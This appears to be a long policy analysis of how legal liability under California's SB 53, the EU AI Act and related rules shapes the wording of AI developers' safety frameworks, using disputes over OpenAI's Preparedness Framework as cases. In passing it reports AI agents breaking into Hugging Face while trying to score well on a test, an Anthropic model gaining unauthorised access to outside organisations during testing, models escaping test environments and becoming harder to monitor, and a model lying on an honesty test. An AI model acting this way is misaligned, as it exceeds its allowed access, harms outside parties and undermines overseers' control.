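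In the EU, people harmed by AI products can sue under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts must presume that a product was defective if the claimant shows that it failed to meet mandatory safety requirements relevant to the harm. Claimants do not have to prove that the developer broke its own promises, so a vaguely worded safety framework gives the developer less protection.

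### Proposals in Congress

Federal legislation could expand or narrow who may sue. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue developers. Developers could be liable for breaching an express warranty, meaning a specific assurance about the product, which would give them a reason to avoid precise statements about what their safeguards achieve. But the bill would also make them liable for unreasonable design and failure to warn, which careful wording cannot fix.

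A proposal by Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow private suits of this kind, impose a federal duty to manage catastrophic risks, and override state laws on that subject. A developer would no longer be subject to California's adherence duty, but far more plaintiffs could sue it if someone suffered harm.

Anthropic's proposal relies more on the federal government. In October 2026, The Next Web reported on a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress and Politico had published. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

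If Congress overrode only laws written specifically for AI, California could no longer enforce SB 53 but could still bring a case much like the one against OpenAI, because the Unfair Competition Law covers every kind of business. If Congress also overrode general consumer law as it applies to AI safety, developers would lose one of their main legal reasons to be careful about what they say outside their frameworks.

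### What Nike stopped publishing

The best-known example of a private plaintiff changing what a company publishes also arose under the Unfair Competition Law. In the 1990s, Nike answered reports of abuses in its Asian suppliers' factories with press releases and letters to newspapers, university presidents and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued in 1998, alleging that the company had made false statements about working conditions. Kasky did not claim a personal loss, and the law did not require one at the time.

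Nike argued that it was taking part in a public debate and that the First Amendment protected what it said. In 2002 the California Supreme Court disagreed, 4–3. It held that the statements were commercial speech, which has less protection, because Nike was making factual claims about its own operations to potential customers. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without deciding the issue. Nike then settled by giving $1.5 million to the Fair Labor Association, a group that monitors factory conditions.

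When it settled, Nike announced that because of the California ruling it would not publish its corporate responsibility report for the 2002 financial year and would continue to limit its public events and media work in California. The case cost Nike little by its standards, so the company was probably more concerned about facing more plaintiffs like Kasky, and having to defend every factual sentence in court, than about the settlement.

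Nike also had an interest in making the ruling look harmful, since it had spent years arguing that the decision would silence companies. In November 2004, California voters passed the measure that requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. Nike ended its silence the following April with a report that gave the names and addresses of more than 700 supplier factories, an unusual level of detail for the industry. The sequence fits the idea that companies are more willing to be precise when fewer people can sue them, but campaigners and universities had also been pressing Nike for the list.

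An AI developer could do as Nike did and publish less voluntary material, such as detailed accounts of safety incidents or research on its models' failures. The public would then have to rely more on the compulsory documents, in which lawyers have the strongest reasons to be cautious.

### Shareholder lawsuits and disclosure

Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson studied a 1995 federal law that gave companies more protection from shareholder lawsuits when their forecasts turned out to be wrong. *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information by High Technology Firms* (2001) found that, among 523 computer and pharmaceutical companies, more volunteered earnings and sales forecasts after the law passed, and the average number of forecasts rose. Companies with a higher risk of being sued increased their forecasts more, as one would expect if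 fear of lawsuits had been holding them back.

Everyone became subject to the 1995 law at about the same time, so other changes during the technology boom could have contributed to the increase. *Shareholder Litigation and Corporate Disclosure* (2018), by Thomas Bourveau, Yun Lou and Rencheng Wang, has a stronger design. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative suits, in which they sue directors on the company's behalf. Because the states acted in different years, the researchers could compare companies already covered by the laws with companies that were not. After the change, companies issued more earnings forecasts, voluntarily reported more events to investors, and wrote longer discussions of their results.

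Joel Houston and co-authors found the opposite in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2019). They studied three legal events that changed some companies' risk of being sued more than others'. When the risk fell, the affected companies issued fewer earnings forecasts than the comparison group, and when it rose, they issued more. Forecasts of bad news accounted for these differences.

These findings may conflict because shareholders can sue a company either for being too optimistic, which gives it a reason to say less, or for hiding bad news, which gives it a reason to disclose it early. The 1995 law mainly reduced the first risk by protecting forecasts. A legal change that makes it harder to sue over hidden bad news removes a reason to disclose it.

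An AI developer with a duty to follow its safety framework can be penalized for breaking a commitment, much as shareholders punish a company for an optimistic forecast. It can also be penalized for silence, either under a duty to report safety incidents or through a lawsuit over incidents it concealed. If more plaintiffs could sue on both grounds, companies might report their failures sooner but make fewer firm promises about preventing them. This prediction rests on an analogy, and the studies mainly measured how often companies issued forecasts and how much they wrote, not how specific the forecasts were.

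*Shareholder Litigation and Changes in Disclosure Behavior* (Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk, 2009) examined 827 shareholder class actions over companies' disclosures. After being sued, the defendants gave investors less information, apparently because they had learned that their own disclosures could be used against them. One of OpenAI's disclosures has also been used against it. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August 2026, and about five weeks later LASST used that report to write much of its complaint.

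## Judging a company against its own words

Anyone who accuses a developer of breaking its safety framework has to show what the framework required. Most regulated companies must follow rules that a legislature or agency wrote, but under an adherence duty the developer wrote the rules itself, sometimes before the law existed, and it usually has the best evidence of what they were intended to mean. If a clause is unclear, the developer can defend itself by arguing for the reading it prefers.

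### Who decides what a framework means

Internal records can show an investigator what a company did. Deciding what a clause required is harder, and American law has two answers on who should benefit from unclear wording. Under California's Civil Code, courts should read an uncertain contract term against the party that caused the uncertainty if other methods fail. Courts are more protective of defendants who face penalties. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), a federal appeals court set aside a $25,000 fine because the agency's rules hadn't given the company fair warning of how the agency interpreted them.

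A developer sued under SB 53 would ask for the same protection. The Attorney General could reply that the company had enough warning because it wrote the document itself. No court has yet had to decide between these arguments.

A framework can also give the company the power to interpret it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders, the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. The group also reviews whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, a decision that reflects "holistic judgment" as well as test scores. OpenAI could argue that the framework requires only that the group make these decisions, and that the group has made them.

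American employers have used similar clauses in benefit plans. In *Firestone Tire & Rubber Co. v. Bruch* (1989), the US Supreme Court held that judges should decide disputes over denied benefits afresh unless the plan gives its administrator discretion to interpret the terms. If it does, judges defer to any reasonable decision by the administrator. Employers and insurers then added such clauses to many plans, and several states, including California, responded by restricting them in insurance policies.

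This is fairly direct evidence that companies adapt their wording to what a reviewer checks, because the Court had changed the standard of review but not the remedies. A clause like OpenAI's probably wouldn't work as well against a state seeking a penalty, because a benefit plan is an arrangement between an employer and its workers, while SB 53 imposes a public duty that a company presumably can't appoint itself to judge.

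### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public argument over compliance with SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. It concerned a clause in the second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025. The framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical, for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI. A table lists the precautions OpenAI will take for models rated High in cybersecurity. One entry reads "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and applies to "large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means the model acts against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging their work.

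That entry doesn't mention autonomy, but the risk description beside it does. According to that description, models able to bypass OpenAI's technical controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for a serious cyberattack.

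On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, said that this rating meant "activating the associated safeguards". Much later in the report, OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". The wording could be read as requiring misalignment safeguards for any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity, but OpenAI's "intended meaning" was that they were needed only if the model also had long-range autonomy.

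The system card makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had met the stricter reading. The company monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it acknowledged that this did not prevent harm in the way an adequate safeguards report on internal deployment would require. The result therefore depends heavily on what the clause meant.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that OpenAI called the group's interpretation wrong and said it was "confident in our compliance". OpenAI said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The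 Midas Project said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

Based on the text alone, the critics' reading seems stronger. The framework uses the word "Require," and the drafters made that requirement conditional on large-scale internal deployment but not on autonomy. Another table in the framework covers long-range autonomy separately. If a model has that ability and is also rated High or Critical in any category, the table lists a misalignment safeguards report as a "potential response." On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity entry would add little to the autonomy entry.

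OpenAI can still reasonably argue that if only an autonomous model could cause a particular harm, there is less reason to require the safeguard against it for a model that isn't autonomous. The table calls its precautions "risk-specific safeguard guidelines", which suggests that each one is meant to address the risk described next to it. The framework also lets a company cite "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as one of the claims showing that it is protected against a misaligned model.

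Even on the critics' reading, OpenAI might have met the requirement by showing that GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously. But it would have had to show this in a safeguards report, with evidence of how well the protection worked and an assessment of the remaining risk. On OpenAI's own reading, it could skip that part of the report.

| What the company knows about a model rated High in cybersecurity | OpenAI's reading | The critics' reading |
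|---|---|---|
| It lacks long-range autonomy | No misalignment safeguards required | Safeguards required; the company may rely on the lack of autonomy if it can show it |
| It may or may not have long-range autonomy | Unclear; OpenAI proceeded as if none were required | Safeguards required |
| It has long-range autonomy | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |

GPT-5.3-Codex arguably belonged in the middle row. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests or thresholds for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a coding benchmark. The other evidence in the system card is mixed. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, up from 53% for its predecessor, and OpenAI thought this suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But it solved none of the challenges set by the security company Irregular that required it to plan and carry out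 attacks in several stages.

OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, yet it required nothing more for autonomy because it lacked proof of that ability. The blogger thezvi, in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, argued that a company that can't rule out a dangerous ability should assume the model has it. This is a sensible safety policy but a less convincing reading of the framework, which sets no High level for autonomy and doesn't tell staff what to do when they are unsure.

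No official finding about the release is public. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law and would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The introduction to the state's November complaint over the Hugging Face attack doesn't settle the matter either.

### Was the ambiguity deliberate?

This episode is weak evidence that liability makes companies write vaguely. OpenAI published the clause five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so it can't have been a reaction to the penalties in the final law. The company could have fixed the wording before January 2026, but it may have overlooked it.

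There is also some evidence that the text really was confusing. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, concluded that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger misalignment safeguards. Its author still found the role of long-range autonomy unclear after "some exegesis". OpenAI's claim of ambiguity therefore has some support from a reader critical of the company, but the support is limited because the review still took cybersecurity to be the one clear trigger. Its author mainly wondered whether autonomy might also trigger the safeguards for models rated High in other areas, which would have made the duty wider than the critics later claimed.

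OpenAI could use the ambiguity to answer the accusation, and perhaps to defend itself in court, but it still received bad publicity. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets companies choose their own plans and change them. thezvi thought OpenAI had broken the law but was uneasy about the lesson for other companies, since he saw OpenAI as being in trouble for making good commitments and admitting it hadn't met them. Critics would have had less basis for accusing a developer that had promised less or left the explanatory note out of its system card.

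The same post argued that the possible fine was too small to justify delaying the release by even a day. If OpenAI's managers agreed, they would have had little reason to create an ambiguity deliberately to avoid the fine.

### The argument over "Critical"

In July 2026, the Hugging Face attack raised a more serious question under the same framework. By OpenAI's account, the agents ran on two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which had just come out, and a stronger one that the company had not released. The framework contains an unusually firm promise for models rated Critical in cybersecurity: OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards adequate for that level.

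A model can qualify as Critical in either of two ways:

- it can find and build working exploits for previously unknown flaws, "of all severity levels", in many well-defended critical systems without human help;
- it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets, given only a general goal.

In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), Calvin said the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading, because the models had worked independently over a weekend and combined several previously unknown flaws. But he acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, because it was unclear whether the flaws covered "all severity levels" and OpenAI might say the models also had to gain deep control of a computer's operating system.

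The other half of the definition doesn't refer to severity, so the critics might do better to rely on it. The models had devised an attack on another company while trying to do well on a test. OpenAI could still dispute whether the strategy was "novel" or the target "hardened". The framework doesn't explain either word, and a reviewer would need expert evidence on both.

OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical. It said it was conducting a review with outside advisers and would publish a technical report. That was reasonable two weeks after the attack, but it shows a weakness in a promise to halt. The duty to halt begins when a model reaches the threshold, but outsiders may have to wait for the company to decide whether it has. A developer that takes a month to decide could keep developing the model in that time, unless its framework sets rules for the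 review period.

In August OpenAI was more cautious with another model, the forthcoming Astra. It announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra and was pausing some work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). It had treated the High rating the same way in February, when doubt was enough to trigger precautions. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, presents the evidence about Astra as separate from the Hugging Face incident. The company therefore slowed work on a model it thought might be Critical without conceding that the models behind the attack had been Critical. By then it was also rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

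The Astra decision suggests that a firm promise can affect a company's conduct even when it is debatable whether the promise applies. But OpenAI had just suffered a notorious security failure and was under political pressure, so it might have slowed down without any written commitment.

The attack also weakened the defence that OpenAI had used in February. OpenAI had escaped an accusation then by explaining in the system card that it meant to require misalignment safeguards for models with both a High cybersecurity rating and long-range autonomy. That explanation made the next accusation easier to state, because agents that kept up an attack for more than two days plainly had some long-range autonomy. "So where are the safeguards now?" Johnston asked.

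Even the document's legal status can cause confusion. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's commitments as legally binding under California law, but in July called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. A prosecutor would have to prove that the document is all or part of the framework the company adopted to comply with SB 53. Publishing several overlapping safety documents therefore gives a company another possible defence.

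### Precise clauses and their scope

Companies can also dispute which models a precise clause covers. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on the test. xAI said the threshold didn't apply because the model was designed for coding.

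In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had carried out further tests. A week afterwards it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which led Gallagher to suspect that the Deep Think update had been running on a new model.

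In both cases the company had a reply that an outsider could not easily disprove, but the replies would not hold up equally well. An investigator with a subpoena could find out which model Deep Think was using. xAI's argument depends on whether its framework excluded coding models, which anyone can check by reading it. Specific wording still helps the enforcer because it leaves the company with fewer and weaker arguments. Neither dispute tested SB 53 on this point, because xAI released its model before the law took effect and Google's case has produced no known official finding.

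### Good faith and candour

SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements about risk and compliance, but does not excuse a failure to follow the framework. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, if the critics' reading is right, OpenAI's announcement that it was "activating the associated safeguards" was at least incomplete. The company could say that it honestly and reasonably believed the misalignment safeguards were not among them. The less clear the framework, the more reasonable that belief looks, so ambiguous wording helps a company answer both the accusation that it broke its framework and the accusation that it misdescribed its compliance.

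The note in the system card told readers how OpenAI interpreted the clause, which made it much harder to argue that the company's statements about compliance were misleading. But the note also gave critics much of the evidence they needed to allege a breach of the framework. A lawyer who cared only about the ban on false statements would want such a note, while one who cared only about the duty to adhere to the framework might want to leave it out.

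Legislators could reduce this conflict by extending the good-faith exception to cover the adherence duty. Companies would then have less reason to avoid precise promises, because the exception would protect them if they made an honest mistake about their safeguards. But a developer could defend almost any convenient reading of its own text as sincere, and the state would have to prove otherwise. Limiting the exception to mistakes of fact, such as an incorrect laboratory result, would avoid much of that problem.

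Companies can achieve something similar by drafting carefully. The specific example clause forbids deployment until two safeguards "have each passed" an outside test. It could instead forbid deployment until the laboratory has reported in writing that they passed. A mistaken report would then not put the company in breach, and an outsider could still check the promise against a dated document. But the clause would guarantee only a report, leaving the public with the risk of a bad test.

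### Being specific now and revising later

The right to amend a framework makes specific wording less risky if the developer amends it in time. For example, a developer can promise a particular test in January, discover in March that the test is useless, and replace it before releasing its next model in May.

OpenAI apparently noticed the problem with its clause before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, since the system card published that day contained the note. It could have amended the framework to include the same explanation and given its reasons for the change. Anyone judging the release by the amended text would have had a much weaker case against OpenAI. Calvin criticized OpenAI for neither admitting that it had departed from its plan nor updating the plan before the release.

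Even an amendment just before the launch might have been too late. The disputed clause covers large-scale use inside the company, and staff were using the model before its release. thezvi quotes OpenAI's announcement that the Codex team used early versions to debug the model's own training and manage its deployment. If that use was large enough to count, any breach began before the 5 February launch, on a date that only OpenAI knows. A developer that makes promises about internal use has to notice that they need amending well before the product is ready.

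Amending a framework doesn't undo an earlier breach, because SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to comply with its framework and nothing in the law lets a new version apply to earlier conduct. A company that rewrites a clause straight after breaking it may strengthen the case against itself, because the change suggests that the old text prohibited its conduct. This argument could be used against OpenAI, which promised to make its meaning "more explicit", though the company can fairly answer that people also clarify texts that others have misread.

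If a court counts each day as a separate violation, a developer that has already broken its framework can still limit its penalty by amending it. Suppose a developer releases a model in breach of its framework, notices after 20 days and changes the clause to permit what it is doing. Its maximum penalty in California would be $20 million, compared with $180 million if the breach continued for 180 days. This gives the developer a strong incentive to weaken the promise quickly, which is probably the opposite of what legislators wanted. Restoring the promised safeguard would also stop the violations from accumulating, but might take longer than amending the clause.

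The requirement to give reasons constrains developers somewhat, because the published justification is itself a statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk and is therefore covered by the ban on false statements. A developer that loosens a clause to meet a launch date can't safely attribute the change to new research. It can still give a true but uninformative reason, such as wanting more flexibility, because the statute doesn't require a good reason.

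A developer has 30 days to publish a change to its framework, which leaves another gap. It could adopt a weaker version on the morning of a release and publish that version four weeks later. If the new version binds the company as soon as it is adopted, the public would spend those weeks judging the release against commitments that no longer applied. A court could instead hold that a developer must comply with the framework it has published, since the statute puts the duties to comply and to publish in the same sentence. Until a court does so, a cautious company should publish a change before relying on it.

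### Engineering standards in chemical plants

Chemical plants and investment firms have had similar duties for much longer. Since 1992, a standard from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency, has required employers whose plants handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to "establish and implement" written procedures for maintaining equipment. They must also document that the equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices". These practices come mostly from codes published by engineering bodies, but OSHA also accepts a company's own internal standards if they are sound enough.

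In June 2015 OSHA told its inspectors how to interpret the standards employers had chosen. If a standard used "shall", inspectors should presume that a departure was a violation. If it used "should", they should check whether the employer had documented that its alternative was at least as protective. Industry objected that this came close to turning recommendations into requirements. In May 2016 OSHA replaced the guidance with a softer version, under which departing from a "should" is not presumed to be a violation.

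This can give engineers a reason to write weaker internal standards. Suppose a published code calls for an inspection every five years and a cautious plant sets itself a limit of two. If the plant waits until the third year to inspect a vessel, an inspector could argue that it has failed to implement its own procedure, while a neighbouring plant that copied the code could wait just as long and still comply. The cautious plant could protect itself by writing that staff "should" inspect every two years, or by adopting the five-year limit.

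It could not protect itself by writing ten years, because the published code would still count as evidence of good practice. Employers therefore risk punishment for their own words mainly when they promise more than the accepted minimum, and defensive drafting can lower the standard they must meet only to that minimum. AI developers have no comparable body of settled engineering codes, and neither California nor New York makes them follow one, so defensive drafting can lower their standard much further.

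### Compliance manuals at investment firms

Since 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required registered investment advisers to "adopt and implement" written policies "reasonably designed" to prevent violations of the law that governs advisers. The SEC can penalise an adviser for ignoring its own policies without proving that a client lost money or that the adviser broke any other rule.

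In November 2022 Goldman Sachs Asset Management paid $4 million to settle a case of this kind, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The firm sold investments chosen partly on environmental and social grounds. For about a year it had no written policy on how to research companies for one of these products. It then adopted a policy that required staff to complete a questionnaire on each company before selecting it, but staff often completed it afterwards.

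The questionnaire rule was as easy to check as the specific example clause, and its precision made the breach easy to prove. But having no rule would not have protected Goldman, since the SEC also faulted it for the period when it had none. A manual that only told staff to do "appropriate" research might have failed the test of reasonable design.

In a November 2020 notice about their inspections, SEC staff criticised advisers that did not carry out steps their manuals required, and others that used off-the-shelf manuals with little connection to their business. Compliance lawyers still commonly warn advisers not to write down a procedure they won't follow, so the incentive to promise less remains. But an adviser that leaves too much out of its manual risks criticism at its next inspection.

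Advisers, like AI developers, can amend their own documents and must review them every year. The adviser's review must consider whether the policies in its manual are adequate and how well the firm has carried them out. If an adviser deletes a burdensome procedure, the remaining policies must still be reasonably designed to prevent violations. A developer in California that deletes a burdensome safeguard from its framework must publish the new text and a reason for the change.

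## Judging whether the framework is good enough

An American investment adviser has to write adequate policies and follow them. AI developers currently face a comparable demand only in Europe, where the Commission can find a company's precautions inadequate even if the company kept all its promises. In the earlier worked example, this kind of review made the discretionary clause more expensive if the reviewer was likely enough to object to it. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, but has so far used that power only to ask questions.

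### What the code asks companies to write

In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask each signatory to set out in advance how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The company does this mainly by setting risk tiers, which are levels of danger defined by what a model can do. In the copy of the chapter published by the Future of Life Institute, the tiers have to be "measurable", and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. If tiers don't suit a particular risk, the company may use other criteria, except for four listed dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

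The company must also explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable. It has to leave a safety margin, because tests can understate what a model can do and people may find ways around safeguards. The company may keep developing, selling or using the model only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria.

These requirements leave a company much less freedom in describing a danger than in describing its response.

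| Part of the framework | What the code requires | Room for discretionary wording |
|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers | Measurable levels based on capabilities, including one the model has not reached | Little |
| Trigger points for extra tests | A description and justification of each, based for example on time, computing power or stage of development | Some, since the company chooses the triggers |
| Decision that a risk is acceptable | An explanation of how the tiers are used, with an "appropriate" safety margin | Some |
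| Mitigations for each tier | A "high-level description" | A lot |
| Responsibility for risk | Who holds it, and whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to proceed | Little |
| Updates | A dated log of what changed and why | A lot, since nobody has to approve the change |

The chapter uses "appropriate" throughout, but in a different sense from the discretionary example clause. The glossary defines it as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk. If a company promises safeguards it considers appropriate, its own opinion is the test, whereas under the code an official can decide that the company's opinion was wrong.

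The drafters also wanted readers to interpret the code in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company would therefore struggle to rely on a convenient ambiguity in the code if doing so left a serious risk unmanaged. The drafters did not extend this rule to the companies' own frameworks, so a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex could still arise in Europe.

A reviewer would also need something to compare a framework with. The code defines "best practice" as what providers of the most advanced models accept as the best methods at the time, and "state of the art" as the forefront beyond best practice. Frameworks must be state-of-the-art, which should push each company to match the most rigorous one. But if all the leading companies write vaguely, even the most rigorous framework will be a poor example. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and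 gave the best one only about a third of the available marks.

### The example clauses under the code

The discretionary example clause would fail because the code requires a measurable tier for biological weapons and the clause doesn't have one.

The specific clause has a measurable threshold, but the AI Office could still object to it. The company would have to justify the 60% threshold and say what margin it allows for a model that scores 58% only because the testers failed to draw out its full ability. The company would also need a higher tier once a model had scored 64%.

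A company could probably satisfy the code with something in between, such as this invented clause:

> If a model scores above 60% on the Harrow Biology Test, we will filter weapons-related queries and restrict access to the extent needed to keep the risk acceptable.

An outsider can check the trigger as easily as in the specific clause. The action is harder to check because the clause doesn't specify how good the filter has to be or whom the company will exclude, so California's Attorney General could prove a breach only if the company did almost nothing. The code may therefore make companies more precise about when they will act, but not much more precise about what they will do.

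Much of the missing detail goes into a separate Model Report, which a signatory must normally give the AI Office by the time it puts a model on the market. The report describes every safety measure the signatory has implemented and the limitations of each. It also includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The signatory must also justify in detail its decision to proceed and name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

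A supervisor can learn far more from this report than from a framework. But the report mostly describes precautions the company has already taken for one model, so it commits the company to little for the next model.

### From submission to a fine

Suppose the company adopts the in-between clause and releases its 64% model with a weak filter. Under the code, it must have finalized its framework at least two weeks before the release and sent the AI Office an unredacted copy. The office does not have to approve the framework or the model, so the company can't treat the office's silence as clearance.

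If officials doubted the filter, they would probably start by talking to the company. The European Commission's FAQ, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, describes "technical compliance dialogues" as "a first tool of choice" and says the office may use its formal powers where these are not sufficient. The company might agree at this stage to improve the filter or rewrite the clause, and the public might never hear about it.

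*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's formal powers as a sequence. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can demand documents, such as the company's own tests of the filter. If these are insufficient, or if the Commission's panel of independent scientists raises an alert about systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.

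Article 93 allows the Commission to require measures ranging from better mitigations to withdrawing or recalling the model. The Commission can require mitigations only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. If a framework were badly written, the Commission therefore could not order a better filter until someone had tested the model.

The company can also offer commitments to address the risk, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies often settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour. The company would again propose the wording, but this time an official would have to approve it. An official who had just seen the filter fail would have little reason to accept "to the extent needed". Investigations could therefore produce more specific commitments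 than frameworks do.

The Commission can fine a company only after sending it preliminary findings and hearing its reply. Christoph puts the maximum fine for withholding information or access at 1% of turnover, but the text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* applies the same 3% ceiling to those failures as to breaches of the main duties. That ceiling also applies to incomplete and misleading answers. A company therefore risks little by being vague in its public framework, but it takes a serious risk if it is evasive when the AI Office asks what the framework means.

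### Fault and judicial review

The Commission can fine a company only if the company acted "intentionally or negligently". California's adherence duty has no such condition, so a company that relies in good faith on a laboratory's mistaken report can still breach the specific clause. In Europe, the Commission would have to show that the company was at least careless, perhaps because it had ignored signs that the report was wrong. The risk of a penalty for an honest mistake is one of the best reasons to avoid precise promises, and the fault requirement removes that risk.

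The fault requirement may also help a company when nobody is sure what the law requires. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar requirement in a 2023 privacy case involving Deutsche Wohnen, a German property company. It held that an authority can fine a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not the company actually knew. An AI developer might argue that in 2026 nobody could have known what counted as an appropriate safeguard against biological misuse. That defence should weaken as the AI Office decides cases, and it would be a poor one for a company whose own tests had shown its filter failing.

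Companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in court. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces the part of the Act that gives the EU's judges "unlimited jurisdiction" over penalties, so they can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. They may be more cautious about the technical judgment behind the fine. In competition cases, they have traditionally checked the Commission's complex economic assessments for clear errors rather than substituting their own. If they treat AI evaluations the same way, a company will need to persuade the AI Office's technical staff at the outset, and a stated threshold backed by evidence is easier to defend to them than a promise to use good judgment.

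### The AI Office's record since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, who has represented model providers, describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

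Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told reporters that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, a Spanish technology site, 2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them.

The Commission took a harder public tone in September, after the summer's incidents. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and mentioned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

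The AI Office then paid particular attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies gave the office documents voluntarily, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews reporting recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Virkkunen said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. These topics concern what companies do more than how their frameworks are worded.

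In November the Commission asked the two companies for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after gaining its enforcement powers, the Commission had announced no formal investigations or fines under them.

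The first investigations may also depend on whether the AI Act applies to the incidents at all, regardless of how good anyone's framework is. The Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model is on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the cases as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The code is broader than the Act here, since its signatories accept that they should manage risk throughout development, including before a model goes on the market.

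If the lawyers who doubt the Act's reach are right, the Commission will have little power over promises about internal testing. A company could write "we will test dangerous models in secure environments" without expecting the Commission to judge whether the environments were secure. California's law explicitly covers risks from internal use, so the same promise could matter more there.

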